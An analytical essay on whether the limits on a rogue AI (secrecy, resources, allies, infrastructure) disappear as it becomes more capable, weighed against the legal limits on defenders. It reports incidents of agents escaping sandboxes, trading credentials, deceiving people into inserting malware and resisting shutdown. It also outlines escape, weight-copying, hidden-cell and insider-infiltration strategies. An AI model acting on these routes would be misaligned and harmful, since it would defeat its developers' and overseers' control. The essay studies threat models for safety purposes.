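# Whether the limits on a rogue AI disappear as it grows more capable

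## Rogue AIs, lawful defenders and the limits on each

A rogue AI is an AI system, or a group of systems, that pursues its own ends against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Lawful defenders are the companies, governments and other bodies, along with the AI they use, that try to stop a rogue AI while obeying laws and policies. A rogue AI obeys no rules, but it has to hide, starts with few resources, has few allies it can trust, and runs on infrastructure that other people operate. Lawful defenders have most of the world's computers, money and people, but those laws and policies forbid some uses of these resources and slow down others.

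People disagree about how long this arrangement will favour the defenders. Some think the limits on a rogue AI constrain only a system of roughly human ability and will disappear as AI improves. Others answer that the defenders' AI will improve too, so the outcome depends on the gap in capability between the two sides.

### What counts as a rogue AI

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025), following the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "rogue AI" only for AI that has already escaped human control and is pursuing its own goals. A wider definition is more useful, because a system can work against its developer without ever leaving the developer's machines. The wider definition still covers only what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes as active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and not the passive kind, in which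 people rely on AI so heavily that they stop deciding things themselves.

An AI can pursue "its own ends" without malice or consciousness. An AI agent (a model that takes actions with software over many steps) can pick up a goal from its training or task, such as a high test score, and pursue it in ways its operators would have forbidden. Some experts think "rogue" is the wrong word for this. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that this was not really "running amok". In Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI*, a security expert argues that "capability is not the same thing as intent" and that the models did much of what the test had told them to do.

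The critics have a point, and it limits how much the incidents so far can show. An agent trying to raise its test score has little reason to hide for a year or accumulate money, so its behaviour is weak evidence about limits that would matter most to an AI with long-range plans. But defenders have to do much the same work to stop a break-in by either kind of AI.

News coverage also uses "rogue AI" for quite different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts them into four types, which in plain terms are:

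- Breaking in. An AI gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day.
- Breaking out. An AI gets past the barriers around a test environment and reaches systems it was supposed to have no access to. The model itself usually still runs on its developer's computers, and only its commands travel.
- Full escape. An AI gets a working copy of itself onto machines that its developer does not control. For today's models that means copying the weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model.
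- Insider infiltration. An AI stays inside the developer and abuses the access that its work there gives it.

Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that AI systems had already broken into and out of computer systems, but that full escape and insider infiltration remained hypothetical. Other sources are consistent with this. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot that left test environments and acted without authorisation on the internet. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes experiments in which agents resisted shutdown and, in a few cases, tried to copy themselves to another machine, but it found no confirmed case outside controlled research.

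Full escape matters more than a break-out because a developer can stop a model that runs on its own servers but not a copy running somewhere else. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very probably run on a cluster of computers that no authority monitors.

The term "insider infiltration" comes from ordinary security work. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and extends the idea to AI systems that do jobs people used to do. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the more exact term "rogue deployment" for a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment's robustness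 is how much monitoring, investigation and attempted shutdown it could survive. METR judged that agents inside the leading developers plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in early 2026, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. "Hypothetical" here therefore means only that nobody has reported a case, and an agent may still be able to manage one.

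### The four limits on a rogue AI

A rogue AI needs secrecy because people who notice it can try to shut it down. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) recounts how an agent built by a team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, opened a concealed connection from the team's training servers to an outside computer. The agent did this without being prompted to. Traffic from the servers that looked like cryptocurrency mining, along with attempts to reach internal network resources, set off security alerts. The team first took the activity for a conventional security incident and then traced it to the agent. The agent had computing power within reach but could not use it unnoticed. The hiding factor is the share of a rogue AI's strength, from 0 to 1, that it can use without discovery. An agent that could seize a thousand processors but would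 trip an alarm by using more than fifty has a hiding factor of 0.05.

A rogue AI starts with a shortage of resources, having little computing power, money or equipment of its own. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent inside a laboratory's research systems that files legitimate-looking requests for extra computing time and uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers. These steps take several weeks. The agent then pays for more servers with cryptocurrency earned from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws in their software. The resource ratio measures how far a rogue AI is behind the defenders. It is the defenders' usable computing power, money, people and equipment, divided by the rogue AI's.

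A rogue AI has few trustworthy allies because it can seldom tell people what it wants, and anyone it does tell may report it. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents in its tests had tried to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project, as Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports. According to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026), the agents invented identities to win those people over. The agents needed a human to approve the code and an honest request would have failed, but people who help because they were deceived will stop when they find out.

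A rogue AI also depends on other people's chips, electricity and network connections, and the operators can cut it off. During evaluations at OpenAI in 2026, agents used a shared server for software packages as a message board to exchange vulnerabilities, credentials and techniques. OpenAI noticed when the agents overloaded the server, and it revoked the credentials, according to the security firm CovertSwarm. The strength of this limit depends on how widely the AI has spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward for a system confined to data centres and much harder for one that has spread across personal computers.

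The limits also reinforce one another. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a short forum essay, points out that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that each task interferes with the others. A large training run would improve the AI but make it easier to detect. It could alternate between quiet and active periods, but this would take longer, and its competitors would use the extra time too.

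### The limits on lawful defenders

Defenders have limits of a different sort, since most of theirs come from rules rather than from weakness.

Law is the plainest limit on defenders. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). A criminal gang might have broken into the attacking machines, which computer-crime law in most countries forbids a private company to do. Liability can also delay defenders. A cloud provider that cuts off a hospital because it wrongly suspects the account of hosting a rogue AI may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to wait for better evidence even where the law would let it act.

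An AI provider's policy can stop a defender even when neither law nor liability would. When Hugging Face's staff fed records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the filters could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". A defender can avoid this obstacle by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, but such models are usually less capable.

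The need for approval also slows governments' responses. *Infinite Potential*, by the American policy research organisation RAND, draws on an exercise in which participants played the senior security officials who advise the US president and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping any international response. A rogue AI doesn't need official approval and can keep acting while the officials work this out.

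The strongest measures also need public consent, at least in a democracy. Vermeer, in another RAND study, examines three ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread across the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to wreck electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. The United States could in theory carry out any of them alone and at short notice. But a pulse or an internet shutdown would do enormous harm to the people it was meant to protect, and it is hard to picture an elected government ordering either without overwhelming public support.

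The restraint factor measures these limits as the share of defenders' strength, from 0 to 1, that they can use while obeying their rules. If the rules prevent nine tenths of what defenders could otherwise do, or delay it until it is no longer useful, the factor is 0.1. Obeying some of these rules also gets defenders the cooperation of banks, police forces and other companies. A rogue AI can get that cooperation only by deceit or pressure.

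### The objection and the reply

The objection to relying on the four limits is that each comes from something an AI of human ability cannot yet do well. Such an AI hides because it would not survive discovery. It is poor because it cannot yet earn or steal quickly, it lacks allies because it cannot yet persuade people reliably, and it depends on other people's machines because it cannot yet build or hold its own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists ways a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might remove all these limits by copying itself to hardware it controls, hacking software across the world, manipulating people, generating vast wealth, and developing weapons cheap enough to build quickly and strong enough to defeat human armies. According to this objection, an AI that could survive discovery would no longer need secrecy, and most of the other limits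 would disappear at about the same time.

On this view, defenders' success against the agents of 2026 offers little reassurance. Each agent they catch makes the limits look permanent, but shows only that this agent was not good enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be "impossible". People who hold the objection expect incidents involving rogue AIs to move from the first group to the second as capability rises, perhaps with little warning.

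The reply is that no superhuman rogue AI will face the defences of 2026. The research that produces one will, at about the same time, give comparable systems to its developer, rival companies and governments. Those systems can run in the open, on far more hardware, and spend all day reading logs, checking identities and repairing software. Something like this has begun: Hugging Face's own AI-based defences did much of the work of detecting the July intrusion, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* compares a rogue AI to one more AI startup, but one that must also conceal its owners and its goals. If the rogue AI and the defenders both become ten times better, the rogue AI is roughly back where it began, still with fewer machines. The people who make this reply expect the limits to move up with the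 state of the art rather than vanish.

The objection concerns absolute capability, meaning what a rogue AI can do against defences that stay the same, while the reply concerns the capability gap, meaning how much more capable the rogue AI is than the best AI its opponents can use. Suppose monitoring software catches every agent of today's ability. If the agents improve and the software does not, the need for secrecy no longer holds them back, so the objection holds. If the software improves by the same amount, it catches them again, so the reply holds. Both claims can be true. The remaining dispute is about how large the gap will become, and how large a gap the defenders can make up for with their greater resources, given the rules that restrict them.

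But equal capability would not guarantee a draw. The offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending, could shift in attackers' favour as both sides improve. That would happen if, say, better AI made some weapon cheap to build but it remained expensive to stop.

The words "can use" in the definition of the gap also matter, because defenders may not be able to use a model as capable as the rogue AI. The rogue AI might be the strongest model in existence and not yet released by its developer, which would leave defenders with the next best. Even defenders who have an equally good model may not have deployed it. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two simulated loss-of-control crises in 2025 and found monitoring and response well behind what AI systems could already do. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling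 Them* (Verma, December 2026) argued that detection still had not caught up. It is easier to believe that defenders will have capable AI, as the reply claims, than that they will have it running in the right places when they need it.

### The evidence on each side

Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, but none fully covers the systems that worry people most. Careful argument can separate the limits that depend on the gap from those that absolute capability alone would remove, but it can't show when that would happen. A formal model can combine the resource ratio, the restraint factor and the hiding factor to calculate the gap above which the defenders' rules decide the outcome, but this threshold is only as accurate as the estimates of those three quantities.

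In some historical contests, a small side ignored the rules and a large side kept them, but everyone involved was human, so the differences in ability were modest. Experiments can set a more capable model against a weaker one with more resources and measure how far capability makes up for resources, though only in settings much simpler than the real world. Assessments inside AI companies and real incidents show how current agents fare against current defences. Capability data show how far the best models are ahead of the next best and how fast that gap is changing. Measurements repeated over time, such as how long a test agent stays hidden from monitors that are also improving, come closest to an early warning, provided someone takes them often enough.

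## How greater capability could loosen each limit

Suppose a rogue AI sets out to rent servers under a false name. It may lose track of a job that takes weeks. It needs money, which takes time to earn. And the cloud company checks who its customers are, and will tighten the checks after every fraud it discovers. More capability would help with all of this, but not equally. Each of the four limits mixes obstacles of three kinds:

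- A limit of skill is a task that an AI fails because it isn't good enough, and that nobody makes harder in response. Greater capability removes it.
- A limit of stock or time comes from something that exists in a fixed amount or takes a while to produce, such as chips, power stations or experimental results. Greater capability shortens the wait.
- A limit set by opponents comes from people and AI systems that adapt to what the rogue AI does. Greater capability loosens it only if the opponents improve more slowly, so it depends on the capability gap.

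Limits that come from a lack of skill disappear as AI improves. How far greater capability loosens each limit therefore depends on how much of that limit is a lack of skill, and intelligence tests are little help in judging that. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates a system's cognitive ability from its autonomy, its resources, the authority people delegate to it and its coordination with other systems. It argues that a system's effective power depends on all of these and on the institutions around it. For example, a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous if it has a company's passwords.

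### Secrecy

A more capable AI can hide better by leaving fewer traces, for example by making its traffic and payments look like an ordinary customer's. It can also do the same work with less computing power, which leaves less to hide. *Economic impact of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an AI that stayed at one level of capability could soon run for very little money.

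A rogue AI probably can't stop improving, because it would lose any advantage over other AIs. Alexey Turchin's *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* describes the conflict this creates, in which the training runs and resources the AI needs to keep up would also expose it. The AI could take its time if other AI projects weren't advancing, but they keep improving while it hides.

A reader of the essay objected that secret training runs are easy, since outsiders know no details of the runs at Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, two AI start-ups. Turchin replied that whoever supplies their data centres presumably knows who the customer is. The reader meant hiding what is being trained, which the start-ups do even though their existence, owners and data-centre suppliers are on record. Turchin meant hiding who is doing the training, as a rogue AI has to. That is harder, though a front company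 with real human directors might manage it.

Greater skill eases the conflict but doesn't remove it. A good disguise lets an AI train and hide at the same time, but a chip busy with training still can't earn money, and large purchases of chips and electricity leave records with the sellers. If the AI stays quiet for years, people will build other powerful AIs, one of which may defeat it, but acting early to prevent them would reveal it. A delay of a few weeks loses it little of its lead, so the conflict is mild for an AI that is far ahead and severe for one that is level with its rivals. An AI that could survive discovery would no longer face the conflict, but that ability depends on the other three limits.

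### Resources

A long forum exchange in 2024 was about whether a rogue AI could buy or steal a significant share of the world's AI chips. It began with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), which used a simple model. If a chip rents for a dollar an hour, an AI that can reliably earn more than that on one chip can rent another with the profit, then more, and the number of copies grows roughly exponentially until it levels off. Segerie thought such a population might become like an endemic virus, hard to suppress and impossible to eradicate.

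The first reply was that this threat is not very compelling. AIs of about human ability would live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with far less computing power, and once they spent large sums they would also have to fool the police. "Superintelligences could do all of this", according to the reply, but by then people would already have given sensitive work to millions of other AIs, some possibly misaligned.

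Other participants thought that a rogue AI could easily get chips, and none of the steps they described seemed to need superhuman ability. The AI could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries, or recruit someone to set up a fake AI start-up. One participant had rented three servers the week before, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, without any identity check. The AI could then split itself into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that the discovery of one would not expose the rest.

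A calculation from the discussion also suggests that scattered servers could run a very large model. In the calculation, a model of ten trillion parameters is spread over 20 servers with eight chips each, which share an ordinary data-centre connection of one gigabyte a second. The servers must pass along about 32 kilobytes for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the connection can carry at most about 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, the chips would run at about 20 to 25% of their capacity. That is wasteful but workable, though a slower connection or a different model design could make it much worse. At Segerie's price of a dollar an hour per chip, the 160 chips would cost about $1.4 million a year, an amount a competent criminal could steal.

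A rogue AI would find it harder to get a significant share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Five per cent of the world's total would be about a million chips, and renting them at a dollar an hour each would cost nearly $9 billion a year. There are also few sellers, since five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The participant who argued hardest that rogue AIs would be difficult to shut down did not claim they could reach 5%, and expected their position to worsen as governments and manufacturers took more care over who got new chips.

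The exchange left open what happens if the leading laboratories deliberately slow down. A rogue AI would not slow down with them, so it might catch up. The sceptic answered that a world able to coordinate a big slowdown could also keep chips from rogue AIs. Another participant thought this might be considerably harder than pausing a few known companies, and guessed that having powerful AIs at large would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work.

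Greater capability would also raise what a rogue AI earns per chip, though perhaps not for long. If anyone can hire an equally good model from a legitimate company, competition will push the price of the AI's work down towards the cost of running it, shrinking Segerie's profit margin. Crime pays better, but sceptics of AI takeover point out that governments can freeze the proceeds. Cryptocurrency weakens that defence, which is partly why *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* classes access to it alone as a dangerous capability. But the AI still has to find someone who will accept cryptocurrency for chips. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for cloud computing. More capable models will probably be able to pass those checks if they stay the same, but cloud companies can change them.

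### Copies of itself, and the argument from numbers

The allies a rogue AI can most easily trust are its own copies. It does not have to recruit them, and they will share its goals if those goals come from its weights rather than from the instructions for one task. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that copies could be enough to defeat humanity even if none were smarter than a capable person.

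Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the model could instead use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research how to run more copies per chip, so their number might soon reach billions.

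Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the method. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI could run tens of millions of digital workers on a narrow set of tasks. They noted that dividing its computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000, some 500 times fewer. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. Running Karnofsky's several hundred million copies on frontier models would take more than all of those chips. Still, the broad claim that AI workers could rival the human workforce in number looks reasonable.

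Who controls those workers matters more than how many there are. An escaped AI with 1% of the chips in Epoch's estimate could run between 330,000 and 1.7 million copies of a frontier model. That would be a formidable organisation, but its opponents could run 99 times as many. Karnofsky avoids this problem by assuming that AIs across the world, including those people use for defence, coordinate against humanity. A balance of power among companies and governments would then not help, because the defenders' own AIs would be working against them. Without that assumption, numbers alone give a rogue AI no advantage over defenders with more chips.

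Copies also stop being reliable allies once the AI starts improving them. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that a misaligned AI designing its own successor would have to solve the alignment problem in secret, or the successor might not share its goals. If it judged building a successor too risky, it might instead escape and try to secure its own survival. This is a limit of skill, probably one of the harder ones, and an AI that solved the alignment problem would remove it for good.

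### Other AIs and human helpers

Karnofsky's assumption that separate AIs would cooperate has drawn a good objection. To conspire, AIs with different owners need a way to find and trust one another, and most proposed methods would also help overseers. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could open email accounts and write to each other, but an overseer could read the mailboxes, or pose as a fellow conspirator and ask about the plan. More ambitious proposals have AIs inspect each other's code to verify their goals. But a company has better access to its own model than an outside AI does, so a tool that reveals a model's goals to another AI should reveal them to the company first.

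Trust between AIs is therefore unlikely to become easy while oversight stays hard. AIs could still cooperate more loosely, which takes much less trust, as OpenAI's agents did when they traded credentials on a shared server. A sufficiently capable AI might also fool its overseers' tools, although the overseers can use AI to build better ones. The outcome depends on how capable the AI is compared with those tools.

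Other AIs may compete with a rogue AI. In the discussion of *The Bullseye Framework*, a forum essay sceptical of AI doom, one participant argues that specialisation makes it very unlikely that a single agent could gain control of the world, because it would have to outdo the vast majority of human and AI agents. Another thinks that even unspecialised AIs could eventually surpass the best human specialists. Both could be right, because an AI that surpasses human specialists might still lose to specialised AIs.

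Karnofsky imagines AIs winning human allies through a mixture of deception, blackmail and honest promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. These allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, giving the AIs a headquarters that looks lawful. Sceptics doubt that an AI could hold such a following together. Napoleon and Genghis Khan relied on personal presence and a record of success, which are hard to convey by text or video, and an AI that works through a human front man depends on that person's loyalty. The usual reply is that many people in history have ruled through someone else, and that models learn about people from the whole internet and millions of conversations.

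The sceptics seem right to doubt that a rogue AI could sustain a mass movement, but wrong to doubt that it could recruit a few people. AI agents have already deceived individuals into helping them, and greater capability should make this easier. Keeping thousands of people loyal for years is harder, because the police would offer rewards, rival AIs would warn the followers, and both would adapt to what the AI did. Turchin describes an alternative in which the AI needs only one ally, the owner of a large AI company, and offers a bargain: "You make me God and I make you God too." The owner already has the chips, the lawyers and a lawful reason to use them. This is speculation, and the owner would still have to deal with staff, investors and a government. But with such an ally, the AI would have much less need for secrecy and would not have to defeat anybody first.

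### Infrastructure

Every AI now depends on an enormous number of people. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. Power stations need crews and spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Each step relies on a few key firms, and engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads.

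Cotra (2026) argues in *Self-sufficient AI* that to be independent of humans, AIs would have to be able to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the data centres. To expand, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and construct new buildings and power sources. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that AIs will be able to do this within ten years.

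Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance that AI will no longer need humans within twenty years at less than 10%. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra disagree largely about whether robots are limited by their software or their hardware. Cotra suspects the software, which better AI would fix. Lee points to hands, batteries and repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is of little use, however clever its software. Lee also doubts that AIs would have the tacit knowledge they need. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and expects smarter systems to work out the rest by trial and error.

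An AI might not need to reproduce the whole modern economy. It could run for a time on existing chips and salvaged machines. A 2016 paper from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, which Jack Clark describes in a newsletter, proposed starting a self-sustaining robotic industry on the Moon with about 41 tonnes of equipment in its baseline case, and eventually making chips there. Nobody has built anything like it, but the design suggests that a starting base could be small if its machines were good enough.

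Critics of takeover scenarios think they leave out how long it takes to develop and build new technology. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and fit out. New technology needs raw materials, precise manufacturing and repeated tests, and even a superintelligence could not simulate everything. The critics also doubt that science speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers, since the number of papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in seventy years without obviously faster progress.

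One reply compares a superintelligence to a speedrunner, who finishes a video game far faster than a good ordinary player by knowing exactly what to do. It puts the time from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic machines at between a day and five years. The critics' examples show how long human institutions take, with their budgets and committees, and don't set a minimum for a superintelligence. But the reply offers no experiment to support its range. The safest reading is that greater capability reduces the number of failed attempts much more than the time each attempt takes.

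AI Impacts adds that an AI would have to practise all this before relying on it, and that people would find it much easier to notice an AI running a chip factory than to detect an AI lying about its goals. But an AI running a chip factory would be easy to notice only while that is unusual. If manufacturers automate as fast as Cotra expects, the AI can practise openly as part of its assigned work.

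A rogue AI may also not need full independence. Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI. If that number fell to thousands, the AI could rely on people it had coerced or won over. Lee doubts the number could fall so far, because mines, forests and telephone lines all need people on site. Independence matters most if the AI wants to wipe out humanity, since an AI that only wanted control could leave people at work. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction, including being able to carry on without human support and to persuade people to help it and hide its actions.

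### How the limits divide

The table sorts the main obstacles by what would remove them.

| Limit | Skill | Stock and time | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Running a long operation without mistakes | Progress lost while hiding | Monitoring and identity checks |
| Resources | Earning or stealing without help | Number of chips in existence | Frozen accounts, refused sales, rivals who undercut its prices |
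| Allies | Building a successor that keeps its goals | Chips for copies to run on | Overseers who read messages or pose as allies |
| Infrastructure | Learning to run chip factories and repair robots | Building plants and machines | Power cuts, blockades and force |

A sufficiently capable AI would overcome every limit in the skill column, whatever the defenders did. The limits in the opponents column would hold as long as the defenders kept up. Limits of stock and time are harder to classify, because a delay protects people only if they can use it. If an AI needed three years to build power stations, defenders would have three years to find and stop it. If they could no longer stop it, the delay would only postpone the result. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues this in response to Vermeer's scepticism, saying that the AI has no reason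 to hurry once people have lost control.

A rogue AI with its own power and chips would also weaken several of its opponents' measures at once, even if the capability gap had not changed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect on an AI that can replicate and has secured its own computing power or energy. Most of these measures work by cutting off something the AI needs from others.

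### An AI hidden inside its developer

An AI that never leaves its developer avoids much of this work. It doesn't need to rent chips, because it already runs on some of the largest clusters in the world. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories still use less than half of all AI computing power, but their share is growing. The developer pays for the electricity, replaces broken hardware and guards the building. Thousands of copies may already work there with permission to write code and start experiments, and employees help them without having to be persuaded.

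Turchin's conflict nearly disappears as well. A large training run is normal business in an AI company but would attract more attention in a rented data centre. Karnofsky describes AIs that exploit security holes in the company's servers to appear hard at work for the company while using the same machines for their own plans. Such an AI needs to hide only the difference between what it is doing and what its managers think it is doing, so its hiding factor could be much higher than that of an escaped AI with the same ability.

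Opponents close to the AI set nearly all the limits that remain. The developer can record everything the AI does, narrow its permissions, test copies of it separately and switch it off. To measure how well such defences work, METR placed a tester inside Anthropic for three weeks with instructions to think like an evil Claude, as Wiblin recounts in *Landmark new METR report*. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that human approval helps only if the reviewers have the information, time and practical power to refuse. If the hidden AI is the developer's best model, the AI that monitors it can be at most equally capable, and may be another copy of the same model.

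## Defenders with AI of their own, and the rules they must follow

Several of the limits on a rogue AI hold only while its opponents keep up with it. People who expect the limits to last think the opponents will keep up, because they will have capable AI too. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting an AI to pursue what the people responsible for it want), has given one of the clearest versions of this argument. He treats the contest as one over resources and asks how much the side with most of them can expect to keep.

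### Matching a rogue AI's strategy

Christiano supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had argued that the humans should then end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-term future. If the humans divide into 99 groups with 1% of the resources each, and every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry all 100 parties should end up with equal shares of influence.

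The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-term future, a group of humans with similar resources has a strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money or computing power. Humans need that freedom because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

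The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a guaranteed win. If there were one, the first player could open anywhere and then follow the same winning plan, and both players would win, which is impossible. Similarly, the defenders' own AI looks for plans as skilfully as the rogue AI does and finds one equally good. Defenders don't wait to see the rogue AI's plan and copy it, which would often be too late.

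The theorems cover fewer cases than the intuition suggests. One of Taylor's applies only to a very specific type of game, and another requires a coalition of a certain size that already knows the other players' strategies. Christiano doesn't think the strategy-stealing assumption is strictly true, but he considers it close enough to reason from while looking for where it fails. A large majority can also do better than match a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority. Lawful defenders usually do this, as when police arrest a gang instead of trying to earn more than it does.

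### Where the symmetry fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and thinks alignment is the most important. If people can build very capable AI but can't align it, then "build the most capable AI you can" is a good plan only for someone who doesn't care which goals the AI pursues. Developers who can align an AI may still have to make it cautious or have it wait for human approval. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance an alignment tax, and defenders who accept it put themselves at a greater capability disadvantage.

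A rogue AI could also threaten to release an engineered plague, and people can't threaten it with a disease in return. Christiano adds that a minority might demand half of everything and threaten to destroy the world if refused, a threat that a majority that values the world cannot make. Machines are vulnerable because they depend on complicated infrastructure, but cutting off their power may also cut off everyone else's. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter. This could be true even if the defenders' AI is just as clever, because the rogue AI only has to be able to carry out one terrible threat.

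An AI that doesn't mind destroying the world could also use productive technologies that are too dangerous for anyone else. Christiano doesn't consider this a big problem, because causing extinction on purpose looks much easier than causing it by accident. Critics worry more about deliberate destruction. One argued that with current technology, a group with only 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win by striking first, but gave no calculation for that figure and seems much too confident in it. The same critic argued more convincingly that defenders could likewise destroy the rogue AI with overwhelming force, but only once they know it exists. Lawful defenders would usually also need evidence and permission.

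Defenders may also fail to use all their resources. In another of Christiano's examples, the AI spends everything on long-term influence while humans spend only a tenth of their resources on it. Humans hold 99% of all resources, so they spend 9.9% of the total on influence while the AI spends 1%. This raises the AI's share of the effort from 1% to about 9%. A restraint factor of 0.1 would have the same effect. The loss is serious, but defenders still account for a large majority of the effort.

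Rules that slow the defenders' growth could hurt them more than rules that stop them from using some of their resources. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 1% of all resources and doubles them every month, while the defenders start with 99% but permits and safety reviews limit them to doubling every two months. The AI would catch up in a little over 13 months. It would probably struggle to grow that fast for a year without being discovered, so the example shows only how quickly a large lead can disappear.

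Human supervision may be the hardest of these restraints to remove. One critic compared it to playing chess against a superhuman program. You can see that the program is getting better positions, but that doesn't help unless you let your own program choose all your moves. Christiano answers that defenders needn't plan every step themselves. They can tell their AI to gather the kinds of resources they value, keep the defenders in control, and ask later what to do with the resources. His answer seems right for money and computing power, which most people understand, but less convincing for a fast-moving cyberattack, where the AI might have to explain a strange-looking move to an official who has ten minutes to approve it.

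### Whether defenders need every skill an attacker has

The strategy-stealing assumption is about how well defenders would do if they were as capable as the rogue AI, while the defence-offence symmetry thesis is about how capable they need to be. The thesis holds that an aligned AI can protect people indefinitely, without itself harming humanity's prospects, only if it has broadly all the capabilities that rogue AIs could use to threaten human survival. This would mean that weak AI cannot protect people from strong AI, though the defender may need more or less of each capability than the attacker, and perhaps some extra ones.

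The symmetry thesis also describes a different game from Christiano's. His parties all gather the same kinds of resources at the same time. In the symmetry thesis, the defenders first have some time to build defences, and the attacker then looks for a weakness in them. Computer security is the natural example, because the people who protect systems know much the same things as the people who break into them.

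It is also the best counterexample. The team behind seL4, the core of an operating system, proved mathematically that the software is free of large classes of flaws. The proof required skill in writing proofs but very little skill in breaking into systems. An attacker a thousand times better at finding such flaws would still find none, though the attacker might bribe an employee instead. Similarly, a filter that traps particles of a certain size will trap a virus of that size no matter how skilled its designer was.

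The thesis therefore looks roughly true for defences that have to recognise an attack, such as monitoring an AI for deception or judging whether an argument is honest, but false for defences that remove the opportunity to attack. This matters for lawful defenders because the law mostly leaves them free to remove opportunities. A company can verify its own software and filter the air in its own offices without breaking into anybody's computers, so its restraint factor for that work is close to 1. The factor may be close to 0 for hunting a rogue AI across other people's machines.

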